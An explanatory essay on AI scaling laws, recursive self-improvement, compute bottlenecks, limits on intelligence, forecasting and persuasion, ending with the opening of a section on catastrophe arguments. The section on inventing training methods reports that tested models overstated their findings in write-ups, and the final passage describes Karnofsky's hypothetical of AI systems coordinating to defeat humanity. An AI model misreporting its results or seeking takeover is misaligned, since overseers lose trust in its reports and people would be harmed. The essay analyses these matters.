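Before each token of its training text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss measures how badly these predictions turned out, and is lower when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing, more data or more weights. For computing, the curve is approximately:

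*loss = constant ÷ compute^0.05*

Scaling laws let a company estimate how well a large model will predict text before paying to train it, and several companies built much bigger models because of them.

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the same curves show how poorly the models scale. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so doubling it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. In OpenAI's chart, the loss fell from 6 to 3 while the computing rose a millionfold. On the curves for data and model size, doubling accuracy takes about 2,000 times as much text or 8,000 times as many weights.

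Ord argues that better algorithms don't remove the problem. Even if researchers learn to reach every level of accuracy with a third of the computing, the next doubling of accuracy still takes a million times as much computing as the last. DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" scaling law is even less favourable, because the required computing grows faster than any fixed power of accuracy. This is partly because text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of computing can reduce the loss to zero.

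If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a millionfold increase takes six years. By Ord's measure, AI would become twice as accurate in that time.

### Why small falls in loss can matter

A small drop in loss can come with a large gain in ability. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-2, which by the 2020 formula cuts the loss by only 19 percent. Yet GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working computer code. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describe GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2.

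One explanation is that loss is a logarithm. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.25 percent, and a loss of 3 means about 5 percent. The drop from 6 to 3, which Ord counts as a doubling of accuracy, therefore made the correct token about 20 times as probable.

Small improvements in accuracy can also make long tasks feasible. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it has about a 0.004 percent chance of completing the proof without a mistake. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, the chance rises to about 37 percent.

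Ord accepts that usefulness may scale much better than loss. He suggests that financial returns could even grow faster than costs, in which case companies would be right to keep spending. He also thinks the inefficiency of current models leaves room for a large jump, because people reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet. If somebody finds a design that learns as efficiently as a person, developers could run it in data centres built for far less efficient designs.

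Loss is also a weaker guide to new models than it was in 2020, because much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. A chart that OpenAI did publish, for its o1 model, has the same drawback as the older curves, in that each equal gain in accuracy on competition mathematics required multiplying the computing power again.

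### Fixed steps or fixed percentages

Genewein and colleagues describe a range of ways AI capabilities could grow with effective compute. At the slow end, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds a fixed step to what AI can do, so exponential growth in computing brings only linear progress. At the fast end, capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, so they grow exponentially too. The truth could be anywhere between, and Genewein and colleagues think nobody can settle the question in advance.

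The differences become enormous over a decade. Suppose a model scores 100 on a scale with a true zero, and effective compute rises tenfold ten times. If each tenfold rise adds 10 points, the model ends at 200. If each adds 12 percent, as with Ord's measure of accuracy, it ends a little above 300. If each doubles the score, it ends above 100,000, and if the score grows in proportion to effective compute, it ends at a trillion.

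Evidence from recent models supports both ends of the range, depending on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that each tenfold rise in training compute adds a fixed step of about 15 points, whatever the starting level. METR's time horizon, by contrast, has recently been growing roughly tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows at the same rate, which puts the time horizon at the fast end. Since intelligence has no natural unit, there is no reason to treat either curve as closer to its true shape.

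A comparison with past models gives a better idea of what ten billion times the effective compute would bring than the number itself does. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently been enough for an improvement as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. At that rate, ten billion times the effective compute would bring a little over three such steps. Three steps separate GPT-4 from GPT-1, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, so the change would be huge.

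Benchmark curves usually flatten in the end, mostly because scores have a maximum, and test designers replace tests that models have mastered. The flattening is therefore weak evidence that more computing power raises intelligence only slowly.

### A burst of solved problems

Open problems in mathematics are a better check in this respect, because people posed them long before anyone thought to use them to measure AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong contributor djbinder ranked these problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year brought more than four.

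These solutions are strong evidence against the view that extra computing no longer brings important gains, because specialists had failed to solve the problems for years, and in some cases for generations. They also show why a smooth curve can be a poor guide to the effects of AI. If many famous problems were slightly too hard for the models of 2025, one more ordinary step in ability could have brought dozens of them within reach at once.

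The burst of solutions doesn't show how ability grows with computing power. Developers also changed their training methods and ran more agents for longer over the same period, so the count can't isolate the effect of larger training runs. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because its proofs can be checked. If the remaining 68 problems are much harder than the first 32, steady growth in ability would produce fewer solutions in the next six months, while a similar number would suggest that ability is rising faster than the difficulty.

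### How AI could speed up its own improvement

Better models also offer a way to avoid the high cost of scaling, because they can do AI research. This is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. Researchers usually call it recursive self-improvement, though some use the term whenever AI helps develop AI and others only when no people are involved.

Eth and Davidson consider an AI system that can do all the research and engineering work of a leading AI company, with the amount of hardware held fixed. Soon after the system's creation, the company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would speed up at once. The automated researchers would make the software more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them or better ones, and the next improvement might come sooner. Eth and Davidson call the result a software intelligence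 explosion. It would be hard to regulate by tracking chips, because it would require no new ones.

Working against this loop is the tendency of researchers to find the easiest improvements first. The outcome depends on a ratio:

*return to research = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of research effort*

In the economists' research equation, this ratio equals λ ÷ β. If it is above 1, software improves faster than the required research effort grows, so progress accelerates.

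Suppose automated researchers double the efficiency of their software in six months, and twice as many researchers do twice as much work. After the first doubling, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If the return is 2, the second doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work as the first, so the larger workforce finishes it in just over four months and the third in three months. If the return is one half, the second doubling takes four times as much work as the first and lasts a year, and the third lasts two years. If the return is exactly 1, each doubling takes six months.

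Eth and Davidson estimate the return by comparing the speed of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers. One analysis found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. Another found that the cost of running one halved in about half that time. Eth and Davidson use a halving time of six months for both. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the return is probably above 1. The central values in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* also give a return above 1.

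With a return of 2, the doublings in the example would become so short that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. Ord examines this result in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Growth without limit in a finite time requires the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, to shrink towards zero. If designing, training and testing a new model always took at least a month, there could be no more than 12 generations a year. Each generation might still improve on the last by a larger factor than before, so growth could outpace any exponential for a while.

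Ord also points out that these models mostly describe an explosion of labour, because the growth is in the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Since the tasks depend on one another, more AI researchers can't fully make up for a task that none of them can do.

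### Objections to the explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Genewein and colleagues cite, argues that the growth this scenario requires is implausible. He gives five reasons. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he thinks the advocates have offered little. Good ideas become harder to find. A single slow step can hold up a process even if every other step gets faster. Physical resources run out. Exponential growth in hardware brought only steady gains in performance, for example at chess.

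His demand for strong evidence is reasonable for an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude. It does less to weaken a forecast of a few very fast years, which would matter a great deal even if growth then slowed. The other objections describe forces that the models already include or could include, so their strength is what matters. Ord also expects some limit to stop any explosion, though perhaps only after AI had become far more capable.

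Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because more agents and computing bring more waste and repetition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, although he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he spent a year and a half arguing that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

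### Whether experiments would hold it back

Even a very large team of automated researchers would need chips to test its ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. They collected estimates of staff, wages, computing and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024.

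Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing. At a value of 2, if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, companies use about 2 percent more computing per employee. Above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce computing, for instance by designing smaller or better experiments. Below 1, a shortage of computing eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as research advanced, and if they did, a human staff of constant size could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

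The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. The second model assumed that researchers need experiments almost as large as the company's best models, so each experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. The estimate then fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

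Eth and Davidson think the automated researchers could work around the bottleneck, because more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training. But this may not work with fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped large models much more than small ones. If new algorithms need ever larger training runs to be useful, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop getting better models, however good its researchers were.

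### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in one condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, where progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips:

*return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1*

They put the return to research at 1, since algorithms, staff and computing have each grown about threefold a year. For the last factor they use 6.5, the number of ECI points AI gains when the logarithm of effective compute rises by one. The loop then sustains itself if the middle factor exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

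The best available data suggest a lower figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate is right and Claude gave them no benefit in February 2025, their productivity rose by only about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

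The conclusion is very sensitive to the inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic progress reach tenfold a year. If that were right and research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold, the threshold would be higher. That may well be the case, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models rose 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

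Ramez Naam is more confident that the loop is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9 and 15 percent would put it at about 60 percent of the required strength. Naam gives more weight to OpenAI's records, in which a huge rise in token use came with few extra experiments. In his October essay, he also cites a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI had been key to maintaining the existing pace of progress. If so, AI was mainly making up for the growing difficulty of the research.

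A real acceleration can also reach a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses half of a chip's capacity. AI may improve it quickly, but it can become at most twice as fast. They also expect AI to improve first at work that is easy to check, which includes much of AI research. AI could therefore get much better at designing AI without becoming equally good at most other work.

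### The evidence from Anthropic

Newer evidence makes the loop look stronger than Naam suggested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

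METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4-fold if the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the central estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publishing the report.

Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

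The difficult question is whether the speed-up will compound. A new tool that doubles a company's pace gives it only one speed-up. To meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the company's pace would have to keep rising even if it stopped hiring people and buying chips, and Anthropic was doing plenty of both. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some reason to expect more, but the company's inputs will probably also grow during that year.

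Anthropic's output of code is weaker evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than a doubling of each researcher's output, if the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster, and the benefits to users are unclear. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

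### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested the step most important to the loop, inventing a better way to train AI. It asked two models, each with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, to come up with a training method as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

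Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results can't show whether they would have invented it. Their failure suggests that carrying out such an idea is also difficult for them.

The test covered only one invention, and 15 percent of the gain is still some progress. A company could run thousands of such attempts and keep the best, since experiments can measure whether a training method works. But each attempt uses chips, and exaggerated reports would make it harder to decide which results deserve a larger test. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had first studied those questions rejected both sets of results. AI has been more successful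 at well-defined optimisation, which may explain how models can speed up work at Anthropic while people still choose its direction.

### The abstraction barrier

A deeper objection, known as the abstraction barrier, is that more computing may never produce certain kinds of ideas. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it learns the concepts that people already had. According to this objection, training makes a model better at combining these concepts but doesn't enable it to form fundamentally new ones. A model trained on everything written before 1600 might have predicted the positions of the planets very well without arriving at the idea of gravity as a force between all bodies, and a million copies of it would have lacked the idea too. If the barrier exists, AI might master all existing knowledge and then progress much more slowly.

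The objection is strongest against models that only imitate text. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for results that no person has produced. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go using only the rules and games against itself, and it played moves that experts had not considered. A board game has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, so success there doesn't show that the method works for science.

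The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test, and they count against a strong version of the barrier. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Most of AI's results are not counterexamples, which might need no new concepts, only a search through more cases than people can manage. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

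Models may still be unable to introduce important new concepts, which would be a weaker version of the barrier. People posed all these problems in terms that people had invented, and a proof can be new without introducing such a concept. Epoch AI's test required more of this kind of originality, and the models did poorly. But they could also have failed because they chose the wrong experiments to run, which better training might correct. Most human scientists never introduce a fundamental concept either, so a model could match most of them without doing so.

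The effect on the feedback loop depends on what AI research needs next. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may keep finding concrete improvements to algorithms but fail to make major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. They also mention that a narrow system optimizing only for benchmark scores could discover a much more efficient way of learning by chance, which would get around this problem. In mathematics, a more direct test will eventually be whether mathematicians start working on their own problems with definitions that first appeared in AI proofs.

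## Limits that apply to any intelligence

An AI that got past every bottleneck in its own development would still face limits that apply to any mind. Genewein and colleagues sort them into six kinds and stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The table gives an example of each kind.

| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Getting a message to Mars in under three minutes | Computers far more efficient than today's |
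| Real time | Observing a drug's ten-year effects within one year | Finding an early sign that predicts those effects |
| Physical manipulation | Turning a design into a factory without time, energy or materials | Building factories much faster than people do now |
| Ignorance | Recovering a lost book that left no trace | Reconstructing parts of it from quotations elsewhere |
| Complexity | A fast method for playing perfect chess on boards of every size | Beating every human player on the ordinary board |
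| Logic | A program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Telling this for a great many particular programs |

General limits like these seldom settle the questions people care about. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to use them to work out whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

The logical limit in the table, the halting problem, has a short proof. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program stops. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong. Speed and extra copies can't help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on how the checker works. Similarly, Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can generate leaves some true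 statements without a proof. Despite these limits, AI settled dozens of famous problems in 2026.

### The energy cost of thinking

Physics sets a minimum for part of the energy that computing uses. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

*minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2*

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, roughly 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erasure. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

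Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does. The number of erasures a second is seven million times as large. Physics therefore appears to allow a machine to do millions of times as much computing as a brain on the power of a dim light bulb.

The real margin is smaller, because one operation usually erases many bits. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two numbers discards hundreds or thousands of intermediate results. At 1,000 erasures per operation, the factor of seven million falls to 7,000. Carlsmith's estimate is also uncertain, and his range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second gives factors from 700,000 down to 70. Landauer's minimum applies to an ideal device that works very slowly. A fast switch needs more energy, partly to stop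 random heat from flipping its bits.

A reversible computer could in principle get below this limit. It keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so it erases nothing and has no minimum energy use per step. But no reversible computer yet competes with ordinary chips.

Current chips are far from the limit. One of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 1,000 watts, so each operation takes 5 × 10^-13 joules. That is about 170 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, or 170,000 times the minimum for erasing 1,000 bits. At this efficiency, 20 watts would power only 1/25 of the computing that Carlsmith attributes to the brain.

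A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains at 20 watts each. If all of it went to Blackwell chips, they would do about 2 × 10^21 operations a second, or two million times Carlsmith's figure for one brain. So raw computing power millions of times that of a brain is already possible, and the energy limit mostly affects its cost.

Other physical limits are looser still. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, which Genewein and colleagues also list, allows a kilogram of matter to process about 10^50 bits a second. The time light takes to cross a machine constrains the speed of a single mind long before Bremermann's limit does.

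### What a millionfold gain buys in a search

The work needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size that a millionfold gain in computing power makes little difference. Suppose a planner has to make a series of yes-or-no choices and can find the best plan only by checking every combination. Each added choice doubles the number of combinations. A million is about 2^20, so a computer a million times as powerful can handle about 20 more choices in the same time, for example 80 instead of 60.

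Encryption depends on this kind of growth. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. A system that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and a system a million times faster would still need about ten million years. In practice, an attacker needs a shortcut or a way to steal the key.

Many useful problems do have shortcuts. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For *n* cities, the best method that works in every case takes roughly 2^*n* steps, so running it a million times faster would let it handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. Yet in 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points in a microchip layout and proved that no shorter one exists. Their program ruled out enormous groups of tours at once instead of checking each one.

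Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where giving brute-force search more computing power doesn't work well. Progress came from smarter search, such as learning to estimate how good a position is without playing out every continuation. They add that many limits from complexity theory apply only to the worst case, and that approximate solutions often take far less computing than exact ones. On such problems, a better method can help much more than a millionfold increase in speed. This favours Bostrom's quality superintelligence over his speed superintelligence.

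### Which problems are really hard

Computer scientists have proved little about which problems lack shortcuts. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but nobody knows a fast method for solving sudokus of every size. The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

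P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, discusses the AI results on the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes but reports nothing on P versus NP. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, wrote that a solution would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. A proof that P and NP differ would not break any codes, and a proof that they are equal would create that risk only if somebody also found a practical method for solving NP problems.

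Most experts expect P and NP to differ. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent in the autumn, when AI refuted a related hypothesis, and raised it again in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP.

AI discovered the November result, a new limit on any intelligence. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of *n* rows and *n* columns. The permanent is the same as the determinant except that all its terms have plus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows as a fixed power of *n*. The proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. They are far from showing that it grows exponentially,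 as it does in the best known method.

AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists positions for three switches, and at least one of them must be in its listed position. The hypothesis was that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so no such *c* exists.

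According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had independently found a method of this kind on October 16, using 14 million tokens and no human input. Each of the 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote about the same number of tokens.

The refutation has no direct practical use. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is still an exhaustive search for every puzzle with fewer than 2^131,071 switches and rules. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a puzzle large enough to benefit. The method also doesn't extend to all of NP. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too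 many switches.

Still, the refutation is a reason to be cautious about unproven limits. Researchers had used the hypothesis for 27 years to argue that many other problems were hard. Fortnow notes that those problems may still be hard, but this argument is no longer evidence that they are. Proven limits are safer to rely on. For example, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess on ever larger boards takes exponential time, a result that holds whatever the answer to P versus NP.

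### Forecasting chaotic systems

Better thinking also can't replace missing measurements. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. In the simplest case they double at a steady rate:

*error = starting error × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)*

When the errors in a forecast double at a steady rate, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by about 20 doubling times. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, that would add 40 days.

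The atmosphere is hard to predict far ahead because very small disturbances grow much faster than large ones. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. They estimated that making the errors in a forecast's starting data ten times smaller would extend the forecast by at most five days.

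Better methods can produce forecasts with much less computation, but they don't remove this limit. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast produced ten-day forecasts in under a minute on a single chip, and they beat the leading conventional system on about 90 percent of the measures tested. Still, an AI can't deduce the temperature over an ocean if nobody has taken precise enough measurements there.

Many other predictions are still possible in chaotic systems. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July can still be confident that July will be warmer than January. Control is also often possible without long-range prediction. A cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble as it starts, without needing to predict the bicycle's path a minute ahead.

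### Waiting for experiments

Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of a coronavirus vaccine in January 2020, within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after trials in tens of thousands of people. If the designers had thought a million times faster and nothing else had changed, the vaccine would have arrived about two days sooner.

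Better planning can shorten delays like the other eleven months. New vaccines had usually taken around ten years, and this one was faster largely because governments paid to overlap the stages of testing and to start manufacturing before the results were in. But trials still had to last long enough for some participants to catch the disease.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", the benefit of adding intelligence while everything else stays the same. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, who are useless without planes. He lists five factors that could similarly limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics.

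He thinks the returns will be low at first and rise as AI finds ways around the obstacles, for instance by designing experiments that need less time. In biology, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. This is a very ambitious forecast, but it amounts to a tenfold speed-up from what he describes as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate, so by his own estimate progress would increase far less than the intelligence applied to it.

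A higher success rate could help as much as shorter trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If AI chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many approved drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

Other fields are limited by a lack of data. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. This is in tension with Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple, though it could imagine the theory at that point and still need more evidence to choose between it and others that predict the same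 frames.

Simulations can sometimes replace experiments, but Genewein and colleagues note that some systems, including living organisms, economies and societies, can't be simulated precisely enough. Large simulations also take time, and they have to be checked against the real world before anyone relies on them.

Making things is slow for similar reasons. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, passing through hundreds of steps in order. A new process might be much faster, but its inventors would have to build the new machines with the old ones.

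### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of possible performance at some important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chess is different because human weaknesses left machines a lot of room to improve.

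Their argument about forecasting depends on irreducible error, the part of an outcome that nobody could have predicted. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event really has probability *p*, the best average score that anyone can get is:

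*lowest expected score = p × (1 − p)*

For a coin toss this is 0.25 for any forecaster who knows nothing about the throw, however intelligent. Someone who filmed the coin leaving the thumb could calculate how it would land and score close to zero, because the probability depends on what the forecaster knows. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the uncertainty in politics would remain for a forecaster who had read everything and made full use of it.

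AI is catching up with the best human forecasters, but the evidence doesn't yet show it far ahead. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.081 on its benchmark, where lower is better. The best AI model scored 0.101. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a straight-line projection showed them matching superforecasters around November 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report by the investment firm Bridgewater, described an AI system that had already matched superforecasters. Its forecasts were less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the forecasts contained information that the prices didn't reflect.

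Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds if the models reach 0.081 and stop improving near there, but it fails if they keep improving well past that.

Their prediction about persuasion looks weaker. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into particular answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. People followed the model's suggestions about 68 percent of the time and the human persuaders' about 60 percent. The model was also better at steering them towards wrong answers, which cost them money. But the stakes were small, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants in an online study, not salespeople or con artists.

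Persuasiveness seems to grow only slowly as models get larger. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Conversations with models trained with ten times as much compute moved people's opinions about 1.6 percentage points further. If that trend held, a millionfold increase in compute would add about ten points. Training models specifically to persuade worked better, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

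A limit on how persuasive one conversation can be wouldn't restrict the number of conversations. An operator with enough chips could give every voter an hour with the same model, which a political campaign can't do with its best speaker.

### How much room there is above people

The usual reply to arguments about limits is that human brains are nowhere near them. Yudkowsky and Soares write in If Anyone Builds It that machines could approach the physical limits wherever brains fall short. The energy calculation partly supports this, since even its cautious version allows thousands of times as much computing on the same power. Evolution also had to build brains out of living cells, fit them through the birth canal and feed them on what people could hunt or gather, and engineers face none of those restrictions. Genewein and colleagues likewise think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence,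 at least if one counts groups of AI systems.

The human brain's distance from the limits of physics is a good answer to anyone who thinks it is the best possible mind. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they are writing about tasks, not brains. That distance matters a great deal in chess but not at all in noughts and crosses, which a careful child can already play perfectly. A mind with a million times the computing power would only draw against her.

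Even experts find it hard to judge in advance how much room a task leaves for improving on human performance. Mathematicians had worked for decades on many of the problems that AI solved in 2026, and their slow progress could easily have meant that the problems were close to impossible. At least 32 of the hundred most discussed problems turned out to be hard for people but not close to impossible.

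## How the scenario supports the argument for catastrophe

Fast, numerous AI systems would not be dangerous if they worked towards what people want. Writers who expect a catastrophe therefore add a claim about what the systems would try to do. They disagree about how capable the systems would have to be to succeed.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems with human-like skill at research and planning coordinate to defeat humanity, meaning that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He sets aside why the systems would do this. He argues that they could succeed even if none were cleverer than a capable person, because there would be so many of them.

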